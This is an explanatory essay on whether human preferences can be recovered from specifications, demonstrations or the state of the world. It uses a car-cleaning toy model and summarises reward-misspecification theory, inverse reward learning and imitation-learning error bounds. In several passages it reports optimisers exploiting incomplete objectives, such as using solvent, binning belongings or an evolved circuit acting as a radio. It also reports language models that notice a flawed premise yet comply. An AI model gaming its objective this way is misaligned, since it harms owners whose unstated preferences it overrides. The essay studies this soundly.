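# Specifying a task or learning it from demonstrations: how much of human preference can be recovered from data

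## The request to clean a car and the preferences behind it

There are two broad ways to give a machine learning system a task. A designer can write the task down as a rule or score for the system to satisfy, or train the system on records of people doing the task. The choice matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, because a written task seldom covers everything its author cares about. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attribute part of this difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of what they want. Records of what people do may capture some of what they leave unsaid, but how much is an open question.

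Suppose someone asks a helper to clean their car. The request implies only that the dirt should be removed. The owner also wants the paint unscratched and the windows shut before the hose is turned on. The parking permit, the coins in the door pocket and the child's drawing should stay in the car, but the crisp packets next to them should be thrown away. The owner would object if the helper read the letters on the back seat, ran up a bill of a thousand pounds or kept the car until next Thursday. Hardly anyone would mention these preferences when making the request, and few people could list them all if asked.

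*Claude's Constitution*, in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them, and both from "background desiderata", the standards a user might not mention even when asked to spell out the final goals. In the case of the car, the immediate desire is to have the whole car cleaned, not just the bonnet, but not resprayed. The final goal might be to sell it on Saturday, in which case a helper who finds rust under the mud ought to mention it. Keeping the paint and belongings safe is a background desideratum. These distinctions are useful, but the document states what Anthropic intends and is not evidence that any model behaves accordingly.

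Roboticists have run into the same problem. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan recalls worrying about a robot that is told to clean up a room and finds a beautifully built house of cards there. Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that when people are asked what they want from a self-driving car, they answer "collision avoidance", but they turn out to have many other preferences. For instance, they do not want the car to brake so often that they feel sick.

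### The terms, with the car

A *specification* is an explicit statement of a task, such as a rule, a goal test or a reward function, that someone uses to score behaviour. "Use only a soft sponge" is a rule. "No visible dirt on the bodywork" is a goal test, which an outcome passes or fails. *Implicit preferences* are what the person cares about in the outcome but does not state in the request. Which preferences are implicit depends on the wording, so an owner who adds "and mind the paint" makes one preference explicit and leaves the rest implicit.

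A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them. For the car, it might be a video, with sensor readings, of someone who finds sunglasses on the seat, puts them in the glovebox and then starts the vacuum cleaner. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. Leike and colleagues define a policy over histories, meaning everything the system has done and observed so far. This helps because a sponge that fell on the gravel a minute ago may look clean, so the right action, rinsing it, depends on remembering the fall.

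A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers meaning better ones. A designer can write it as a specification, or an algorithm can infer it from data. The *training distribution* is the set of situations the data come from and how often each occurs. For example, it might consist of nine hundred recordings of family hatchbacks on suburban driveways and a hundred of vans, with no convertibles or vintage cars with cracked lacquer.

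### One owner, three numbers

A small model makes it possible to calculate with all this. Describe the car after the job by three quantities, each running from 0 to 1: cleanliness c, damage d and lost belongings b. The owner's true utility, which is how good the outcome is by the owner's own lights, is

U = 10c − 20d − 15b

These numbers are invented for illustration. A careful hand wash that removes most of the dirt, harms nothing and loses nothing has c = 0.9, d = 0 and b = 0, so U = 9. Leaving a filthy but intact car alone gives U = 0.

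Under these weights, damage of 0.05 lowers the score by one point, as much as losing a tenth of the cleanliness scale, so this owner would accept a slightly dirtier car to avoid a light scratch. The best possible outcome scores 10 and the worst scores −35. Cleanliness, the only thing mentioned in the request, accounts for 10 of the 45 points between them.

Real owners don't have such a formula in their heads. The model also leaves out the letters, the bill and the Thursday return, and it assumes that a scratch is equally bad on a clean car and a muddy one. But it provides a fixed truth to compare things with. U has the form of a reward function, but it describes the owner's preferences. A machine's reward function is whatever a designer wrote or an algorithm inferred, and it may differ from U in ways that nobody notices until the car comes back.

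### Three ways to convey the task

The owner, or an engineer on the owner's behalf, can write the rule, which might be "maximise c" or a longer formula with penalties. This method needs no data, but the author must know what matters and be able to assign it a weight. Anything the author forgets has no effect on the score.

Another way is to show the system examples to copy. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to act as the demonstrator did, without first inferring what the demonstrator wanted. In behavioural cloning, its simplest form, the training procedure treats each recorded situation as an input and the person's action as the correct output. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes the aim as matching the demonstrator's behaviour as closely as possible, whatever the demonstrator's goals. A system trained this way can keep sunglasses safe because people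 in the recordings did, even if it has no explicit value for belongings.

Demonstrations can also serve as evidence of the demonstrator's aim. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, and a further procedure then looks for a policy that scores well on it. Suppose the person in the recordings always washes the roof last because she is short and has to wait for a neighbour's ladder. A system that imitates her will also leave the roof until last. A system that has inferred that she wants a clean roof with no scratches can start with the roof if its arm is long enough. However, it may also infer the wrong aim and pursue it competently, which an imitator cannot do.

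People can also show what they want by comparing two finished cars and saying which they prefer. In Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want*, Sadigh calls demonstrations informative but noisy, and says that a comparison supplies at most one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) but is far more accurate. Leike and colleagues build their proposal on feedback of this kind. They separate learning *what* to achieve from learning *how* to achieve it, and assume that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This assumption is plausible for cars, since many owners who could not polish out a scratch can see at once whether it has gone, but less so for damage that takes a winter to show, such as a seal that the pressure washer has loosened.

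### Data, learner, action

A system can get an unstated preference wrong for different reasons. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 language models on 205 simulated phone tasks containing requirements that users expect but never state. In one, two people want to listen to a podcast with one earbud each, so the model has to switch the sound to mono and centre the balance without being asked. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. This figure does not estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because the researchers, from the data company Labelbox, kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and did not let the models ask clarifying questions. The score also does not identify why a model failed. When the researchers reviewed 156 partial failures, they found models that acted without checking settings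 that would have revealed the requirement. A model could also check the settings but not infer the requirement, or infer it and ignore it.

A preference can be learned from data only if the data contain evidence of it. If every car in the recordings was empty, no algorithm can learn from them how much the owner minds losing things. Variety matters as well as quantity. Quanta Magazine describes a robot at the University of Texas that watches a person put a fork to the left of a plate. After one demonstration, the robot cannot tell whether forks go to the left of plates or on that exact spot on the table, but a few more demonstrations settle it. A harder problem, which Soares (2015) raises in *The Value Learning Problem*, is that a training set may miss relevant dimensions that its makers could not think of.

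However, data can contain evidence of preferences that nobody recorded on purpose. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* points out that a room its owner has already arranged is evidence of what the owner wants. If the owner did not care about dirty floors, someone would have walked across them in dirty shoes by now. Spotless floor mats in a ten-year-old car are the same kind of evidence, and they are available before anyone has demonstrated anything.

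Whether a learner extracts what the data contain is a separate matter. Peng, Bobu and colleagues note that learning from demonstrations is prone to spurious correlations. If the careful washers in the recordings all happened to use a blue bucket, a learner may tie careful washing to the bucket. Good results on familiar cases can hide this, as a question that spread on social media in February 2026 shows rather well. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and should they walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, observe that even the correct answer is ambiguous, since a model might say "drive" because the car has to be there or because driving is its safe default. So they wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a tiny edit, such as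 turning a couch into a lamp, removes the hidden requirement and reverses the better choice. Their measure is

S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often a model picks the action that the requirement calls for when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it picks the same action when the requirement is gone. A model that always drives gets a perfect p_A and an S of 0.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest p_A of the ten models, 1.00, but its p_R of 0.18 put it fourth on the paired score. Human raters reached an S of 0.87, and only one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored higher, by a small margin. The human score is a generous reference because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios. A helper who never touches anything on the seats leaves the crisp packets behind and need not know which things the owner values. Even a model that does well on the pairs could know nothing about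 this particular owner. Having the car at the car wash is a condition of success for everybody, but tolerance for a light scratch differs from owner to owner.

Then there is the question of whether the system acts on what it has extracted. Soares argues that a system clever enough to work out what its makers intended is not thereby compelled to do it. People understand that natural selection "intended" the pleasure of sex to serve reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. His argument is conceptual, and he makes it about machines far more capable than people. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, measured something humbler in existing language models. They wrote 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, like carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the premise with numbers that invite a calculation. The model GLM-5.1 noticed the problem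 and complied anyway on 44.0% of the items. It noticed and declined on 27.1%. (The paper's more striking figure, that GLM-5.1 complies 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap, leaves the cases where it declined out of the denominator.)

Wu and colleagues then took the cases where four of the models had noticed and complied, and asked about the fact without the task. More than 90% of the answers were now correct, so the models evidently had the knowledge but failed to use it. However, the researchers selected items that models tended to fail, and a right answer to a different prompt does not establish what happened inside the model when it gave the wrong one. Still, the result fits a distinction that Leike and colleagues draw between the alignment of a reward model and the alignment of a policy, in that a system can contain a decent estimate of what the owner wants and still wash the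 car badly.

### What it could mean to recover a preference

In the weakest sense, a system has recovered a preference if it predicts what the person will choose. Suppose every recorded wash involved an empty car and a soft sponge, so that d and b were always 0. A learner with the reward function 10c, which ignores damage and belongings, explains every choice between those washes as well as U does. An accurate predictor also has to predict people's lapses. If a tired owner usually skips the wheel arches, it will predict dirty wheel arches, even though the owner would rather have them clean.

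Ranking outcomes correctly is a stricter standard. The learner must score the better of any two outcomes higher, including pairs that never appeared in the recordings. The scale of the scores doesn't matter, so a learner that arrives at 2c − 4d − 3b, which is U divided by five, ranks every outcome correctly. The learner with 10c fails because it gives a spotless car with d = 0.5 a score of 10, above the hand wash at 9, while the owner's value for the damaged car is 0.

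The third sense is acting well in new cases, which an owner has most reason to care about. Suppose a convertible arrives with the roof down and receipts on the seats. A powerful blower would get it perfectly clean but scatter a fifth of the belongings, so c = 1, b = 0.2 and U = 7. The hand wash still gives 9. A learner with the right weights for cleanliness and damage, but a weight of 6 instead of 15 on belongings, scores the blower at 8.8 and the hand wash at 9, so it correctly picks the hand wash. But it also ranks the blower above a quick rinse with c = 0.8 and nothing lost, which it scores at 8. The owner would prefer the rinse, by 8 to 7. So a system with a flawed ranking can still act well, at least while the hand wash is an option. A system with exactly the right U could also choose the blower, if it failed to predict that the receipts would blow away.

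## What a written specification leaves out

Suppose an engineer follows the exact wording of the owner's request and scores only cleanliness, so the score is 10c. A machine searching for the highest-scoring method could find a solvent that removes all the dirt and much of the paint (c = 1, d = 0.6). The solvent scores 10 and the careful hand wash scores 9, so the machine uses the solvent. The owner, however, values the hand wash at 9 and the solvent at −2.

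The engineer sees the stripped car and adds a penalty for damage, which changes the score to 10c − 20d and rules out the solvent. But the machine can clean the interior more thoroughly by tipping everything in the car into a bin and vacuuming the empty seats. This gives c = 0.95 and does not damage the paint (d = 0), but it loses most of the belongings (b = 0.8). The score is 9.5, which is higher than for the hand wash. The owner's utility is U = 9.5 − 12 = −2.5, which is lower than with the solvent.

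| Method | c | d | b | Score 10c | Score 10c − 20d | Owner's U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rinse | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hand wash | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Binning the contents | 0.95 | 0 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 9.5 | −2.5 |
| Solvent | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | −2 | −2 |

A helper who knew only the rinse and the hand wash would have caused neither disaster, because both scores rank those two methods as the owner does. The score was wrong from the start, but the error did no harm until the search found the solvent, so the gap matters more as search gets stronger. Extra options never lower the best available score, but they can raise or lower the owner's utility at the best-scoring option. Being good at predicting consequences doesn't help either. In an example on Robohub, a robot crosses a room by the shortest path and breaks a vase. It can foresee the breakage, but its reward function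 includes no penalty for it.

Soares quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who says that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimising it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This happens often rather than always because the system has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect the score. Soares also explains why patches like the engineer's tend to disappoint. When one way of getting a high score is prohibited, the system uses the nearest one that is still allowed. Even simple search can find methods that nobody had in mind. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit on real hardware. It used the tracks of its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

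### When an omission becomes costly

The car example is a single case with invented numbers, so it cannot show how general the problem is. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model to determine when optimising an incomplete objective must lead to a bad outcome.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that a person values, and the person's utility rises with each one. A constraint limits which states are possible. All the attributes use some of the same limited resources, so once those run out, more of one attribute means less of another. For the car, the resource might be the helper's afternoon, since an hour spent scrubbing can't be spent sorting receipts. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

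The person cannot describe all L attributes to the robot, so the robot gets a proxy utility function that depends on only J of them, where J < L. The robot then changes the world in small steps, always within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as possible.

If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

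An omitted attribute can reach its floor without doing much harm. If the only thing left out is the shine of the dashboard, the owner may hardly notice. The main theorem concerns how bad things can get. For any level of utility, however low, pushing the proxy to its limit takes the person's utility down to that level or below if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This holds for every continuous proxy that omits something and rises with each attribute it includes, provided that the possible states with at least a given utility always form a compact (closed and bounded) set. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's loose paraphrase of this condition, changing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either impossible or undesirable. They also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, a robot can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit while the person's utility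 keeps returning to an acceptable level.

One situation that satisfies the condition involves what they call sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the amount of the attribute and C measures the use of resources. The condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, as long as U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and every increase uses some minimum amount of resources. The tenth hour of polishing does almost nothing for the owner, but it still takes time from the care of the belongings, and that loss does not shrink in the same way.

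Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. Utility is the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being), and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, maximizing it puts those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, so utility is about 14.1. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises at first and then falls. The loss is limited because pushing diversity below zero would free no further resources. Losses can grow without limit only if an omitted attribute can keep falling and its decline keeps freeing resources that raise the proxy.

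The car in the toy model doesn't meet that requirement either. Damage and lost belongings are both capped at 1, so U cannot fall below −35, and a machine that reached c = 1 without damaging the paint would gain nothing by damaging it afterwards. The theorem also describes where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins. The early rise in utility may be more familiar, since it explains how people get good use out of incomplete specifications every day, because they stop early or the machine isn't strong enough to go on.

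Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes to the set-up can avoid the bad outcome. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain for the person. But the robot would have to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed, which they admit is hard. In the second, the person keeps revising the proxy, like an owner who comes out every ten minutes and says that the doors are fine now and to mind the seats. This guarantees improvement if the proxy always covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, the robot sacrifices nothing without a gain in the proxy, and the robot works slowly relative to how often the person revises the proxy. Without the second condition, the safest policy in the model is to switch the robot off at once.

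### Why the same gap rarely ruins a contract

People often hire one another on incomplete instructions, and the results are usually fine. Someone hired to clean a car does not throw away the parking permit, even though nobody told them to keep it.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts. The ideal in economics is a complete contingent contract, which fixes what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Nobody writes one, because the parties fail to think of everything, and thinking and drafting cost money. Some facts can't go into a contract because no court could verify them. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Most of these reasons also apply to reward functions, with unsolved learning problems in place of unverifiable facts. Hadfield-Menell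 and Hadfield conclude that a misspecified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for it.

The comparison is limited because a valeter has interests of her own and might skimp on the wheel arches to get home early. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that an artificial agent has no inherent interests, because people program its objectives, and that a conflict arises anyway because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. "Program" overstates how directly training sets an agent's objectives, but the point holds for a machine that faithfully maximises 10c.

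This difference matters for a remedy from contract theory, which is to weaken the incentive on whatever is easy to measure. A garage that pays its mechanics per completed repair gives them a reason to invent faults, because completed repairs are easier to count than honest diagnoses. Paying a fixed salary instead can work, since the mechanics then have less to gain from inventing faults. Weakening the incentive does nothing for a machine whose score contains only cleanliness, c, because 5c ranks every method exactly as 10c does. It helps only if the score has other terms, which gain influence when the weight on cleanliness is reduced.

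Contracts work mainly because they include more than their written terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from Amodei and colleagues in which a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, because courts and custom add implied terms to the agreement. If she breaks it, she may have to pay for it or lose future work, and she would probably feel ashamed. She can work out most of this without legal advice.

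A machine pays no damages and, as far as anyone knows, feels no shame when it breaks a vase, so these can't fill the gaps in its instructions as they do for a person. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that it would need to predict what a community would judge wrongful, and to have a reward function that counts such actions as losses. They reject writing the norms in, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Their proposal was a conjecture and a research programme, not a working system. Language models that interpret vague requests are now the obvious candidates for filling these gaps.

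Custom would supply only part of what a written specification leaves out. It covers the permit and the windows, which matter to nearly everyone, but not whether this owner would accept a light scratch to get the mud out of the door seams. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves treat learning a community's norms and learning an individual's preferences as separate research programmes.

### Would a longer list do?

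Adding a term for each of these two failures, and for each later one, may not complete the list, though the engineer might reasonably expect it to, because a new rule can need exceptions of its own. Sadigh told Quanta Magazine that in San Francisco she has often been stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing across the street. The rule about avoiding moving objects was sensible but needed an exception for bags.

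AI researchers have called this difficulty the qualification problem since the 1970s. The standard example is a rowboat, which will get someone across a river if it has oars and rowlocks, if they are unbroken, and if they fit each other. Anyone can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to use. "A soft sponge does not scratch paint" is the same sort of rule. It holds unless the sponge has been on gravel or used on the wheels, or the lacquer is cracked.

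People manage with incomplete specifications by assuming that there are no complications beyond those they know about. In the *Missionaries and Cannibals* puzzle, six people must cross a river in a boat for two without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Nothing in the wording rules out a bridge upstream or guarantees that the boat will float, but a solver who raised either possibility would be missing the point. McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, formalizes this reasoning by having a program assume that the relevant facts it has are the only ones. He treats the resulting conclusions as conjectures, which a program might act on at once or, more cautiously, set aside while it looks for further facts.

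The qualification problem is worst for lists of permitted and forbidden methods, because every method has its own exceptions. A penalty on outcomes is much shorter to write. The single term −20d rules out the solvent, sandpaper and a wire brush without naming any of them, although someone still has to measure the damage.

The weights needn't be exact either. Suppose the engineer gives lost belongings a penalty of 1 instead of the true 15. Binning the contents now scores 9.5 − 0.8 = 8.7, and the hand wash wins again with 9, so a crude longer list can prevent the worst outcome. But if the convertible comes back with receipts on the seats, the blower that loses a fifth of the belongings scores 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 and beats the hand wash, even though the owner would give it only 7. The weight would have to exceed 5 for the hand wash to win.

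Even the full formula would fail as a specification for a real car. A specialist might get c to 0.98 with no damage and nothing lost, but charge a thousand pounds and return the car next Thursday. That would still score 9.8, because U has no term for money or time. Whether such an omission matters depends on what the machine can do. A drive-through car wash runs on a far shorter specification than U and rarely causes serious trouble, because its brushes cannot reach the belongings inside the car. They can reach the aerial, so a sign asks drivers to remove it. Adding terms to the specification is a reasonable answer for a machine with few options, but becomes less convincing as the machine gains more.

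### Reading the rest from the state of the car

The best reply is that the list will be incomplete, but the machine has other evidence to go on. For example, it can treat the specification as evidence of what its author wanted, and it can infer preferences from the state of the car. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how to learn from evidence like the spotless floor mats. Such evidence is well suited to filling the gap, because the preferences people forget to state are often about things that should stay as they are.

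Some arithmetic for the car shows why an unbroken thing is evidence. Suppose the owner has washed it 40 times. If she didn't care about scratches, each wash would have had a 10% chance of leaving one, and if she did care, 1%. Under indifference, the probability of an unscratched car is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. If she cares, it is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. The spotless paint therefore favours the view that she cares by roughly 45 to 1. After a single wash, the ratio would have been only 1.1 to 1. (These percentages are invented too.)

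Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), does a more elaborate version of this sum. It assumes that a person called Alice has been acting for T steps and that the robot sees only the final state. Her reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and the robot has to infer the weights θ. Alice is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its expected value. She nearly always picks an action that is much better than the others and chooses almost at random when they are about equal. For any candidate θ, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the state the robot sees:

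p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

It then adjusts θ to maximize the probability of the observed state s₀, subject to a prior over the weights. Finally, the robot acts on θ_Alice + λθ_spec, where θ_spec is the reward it was given and λ sets the balance between the two.

The researchers tested RLSP in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares, where the specified reward usually left something out. They compared it with a robot that followed the specified reward alone and with two robots that also tried to limit their side effects. One lost reward for changing any feature of the initial state, and the other for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

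| Environment | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train on a track | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to harvest | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, complete reward | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
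| Batteries, incomplete reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The robot that was penalized for change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple environment, the specified reward was zero, but Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked. RLSP also solved the harder battery task, in which the robot hasn't been told that the train needs a new battery to keep running. A robot that treats every side effect as bad will not replace the battery, because that uses up the new one.

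In the far-away vase case, Alice's route never took her near the vase, so it would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, and RLSP broke it. When the algorithm wasn't given Alice's starting point, it also considered routes on which she would have met the vase, and it left the vase alone. If the algorithm overestimated the length of Alice's past, the robot still learned what to avoid but no longer learned to pick apples, because picking only two in a hundred steps would suggest that Alice didn't want them much.

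The researchers designed these small demonstrations to show the method's properties, and used no data from real people. The robot has an exact model of its world, a programmer has chosen the features, and there are few enough states to work through every possible past. Shah and colleagues call the first two assumptions unrealistic. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed some of these assumptions. Its method learns the features and simulates backwards from the observed state, using models trained to predict the previous action and state. In a physics simulator, it could reproduce certain skills of a simulated body, such as a cheetah balancing on its front leg, in some cases from a single snapshot. It still needed the simulator, and the snapshots came from a policy already trained in the skill.

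Lindner and colleagues also give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. The mess doesn't show how clean he would like the room to be. Likewise, the owner's car is dirty, which is why she asked for help, but a machine that took its state at face value would infer that she doesn't mind the mud. Her request corrects that inference. The request doesn't mention the paint, but the state of the car is evidence of how she wants it treated. The car's state is less useful for the back seat, where the child's drawing and the crisp packets have been lying since March. She may be keeping both, or she may not have got round to clearing either, so the machine would learn more from a recording of her clearing the seat than from the seat itself.

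## What imitation fixes on familiar tasks

A recording of the owner clearing her back seat would show her putting the drawing in the glovebox and the crisp packets in a bag, and a learner that copied her would do the same. If the engineer gave up on formulas and filmed a thousand careful hand washes, nobody in the recordings would use solvent or tip the contents of the seats into a bin, so a learner that copied them wouldn't either. Some of the washers care about the paint, some worry about the repair bill, and some have never thought of solvent. The learner can copy them without identifying their reasons, because they all act the same way.

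### What the training procedure minimises

Behavioural cloning treats copying as a prediction problem, and adjusts the policy π to make the action a that the person took in each recorded situation s as probable as possible. The usual measure of failure is the log loss, a sum over all the recorded steps:

loss = −Σ log π(a | s)

With natural logarithms, a step where the policy gave the washer's action a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a step where it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

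The probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so any probability the policy gives to solvent leaves less for what the washers did, which raises the loss. The same is true of sandpaper, a wire brush and every other bad method that nobody thought to list. Log loss is lowest for a policy that behaves like the washers, so with enough recordings a better optimiser ends up closer to them. Under the score 10c, by contrast, a better search was worse for the owner, because solvent scored highest.

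However, rare departures from the demonstrations barely raise the loss. If the policy gives solvent a probability of 0.001 at every step, the loss rises by about 0.001 per step, which is easy to miss. Over a 100-step job, the chance of using solvent at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10%.

### Small errors over a long job

Ordinary prediction assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. A learner that washes cars breaks this assumption because its own actions affect what it meets next. If the washers in the recordings never dropped a sponge on the gravel, the learner has no example of what to do after dropping one. It may pick the sponge up and carry on wiping without rinsing it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound, and that the bound on total error grows with the square of the job's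 length.

The reasoning is short if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Let the job have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let e be the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert meets, and eₜ the same chance at step t. Until its first mistake, the learner goes through exactly the situations the expert would have met, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most eₜ. After that, training on the expert's situations guarantees nothing, and the learner may pay the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Adding up over the job gives

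extra cost ≤ Σ eₜ · T = T²e

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing because a job of 100 steps can't have more than 100 bad ones. If the learner has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step, and every step from that mistake onwards is bad, it will average about 37 bad steps per job. Kääriäinen considers a learner that predicts a sequence using its own previous output. For the same e and T, his formula gives about 29 mistakes, because a second mistake can cancel the first. The quadratic growth is easier to see with a smaller error rate. At e = 0.0001, doubling the job from 100 steps to 200 raises the bound from 1 to 4.

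Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The washer records some jobs, and the learner trains on them. Then the learner washes cars itself, and the washer says what she would have done in each situation it gets into. The learner retrains on the old recordings and her answers together, and the cycle repeats. Eventually the data include a case where the sponge is on the gravel, along with her advice to rinse it.

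The corresponding bound is linear in T. Here e is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. To get the bound, hand the last step of the job to the expert, then the last two, and so on until the expert does everything. Each handover saves at most u times the chance that the learner errs at that step, so

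extra cost ≤ uTe

With e = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1. If a mistake takes five steps to correct, u is 5 and the bound rises to 5. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the job, u may be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 100. Dropping a sponge has a small u because the washer can rinse it, but stripping the paint off a panel with solvent has a large u because the washer can't restore the paint.

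DAgger's learner also has to reach the error rate e over a wider range of situations. The guarantee is only relative to the best single policy for all the data collected, and it holds after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. DAgger did outperform earlier methods at steering a kart in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. With real cars, the early rounds would put a partly trained system in control and risk damage.

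### Newer results on long jobs

The quadratic bound has long been a reason to prefer interactive methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues show that behavioural cloning with the log loss often does as well without them. Let R be the largest total reward that a whole job can earn, n the number of recorded jobs and |Π| the number of candidate policies. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward lost relative to the expert satisfies

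shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The length of the job doesn't appear in the bound. With a thousand recordings, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.14R. If the owner values the whole job at no more than 1, the shortfall is at most 0.14, whether the job takes 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T, and the shortfall for 100 steps is at most 14. Even then, the bound grows only linearly with the number of steps.

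The proof counts whole jobs instead of steps. The chance that the learner and the washer would disagree at least once in a job is the same whichever of them does the washing, because both go through identical situations until they first disagree. An error measured on her jobs therefore carries over to the learner's jobs without a multiplier, and it shrinks with more recordings at a rate that doesn't depend on T. The older bound still holds for a given e, but the new result differs in how small the error gets when the learner trains on n complete jobs.

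This result depends on three assumptions. One of the candidate policies must be exactly the expert's, which fails if the washer feels grit through her fingers and the learner has only video. Foster and colleagues have some guarantees for this case but do not study it in depth. The policy must also share its parameters across steps, as neural networks normally do, instead of using a separate rule for each step. Finally, the expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. If she varies her actions at random and every step can earn reward, the number of recordings needed may again grow with T². In experiments with a simulated walking body and the Atari game BeamRider, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall.

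Both lines of analysis treat each action as either right or wrong. That suits a choice between sponge and brush, but not the question of how hard to press. A learner can get very close to the right pressure at every step and never match it exactly, which makes its error rate 100% and both bounds useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the consequences can be severe. They construct a family of problems in which a learner can get its error in the expert's situations down to the order of ε, but where any simple policy has, on at least one problem in the family,

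error in use ≥ C · min(1.05ᵀ · ε, a cap)

where C does not depend on T, and the cap depends on how smooth the policy is. At T = 100, 1.05ᵀ is about 131.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems, each with its own expert. In both, the effect of a small disturbance dies away exponentially, with or without the expert in control. But either expert's behaviour would be unstable in the other's system. The learner doesn't know how its system responds to its actions, and it has too few demonstrations to tell which of the two it is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems but would not imitate either expert, and any simple policy that does imitate makes small errors grow in one of them.

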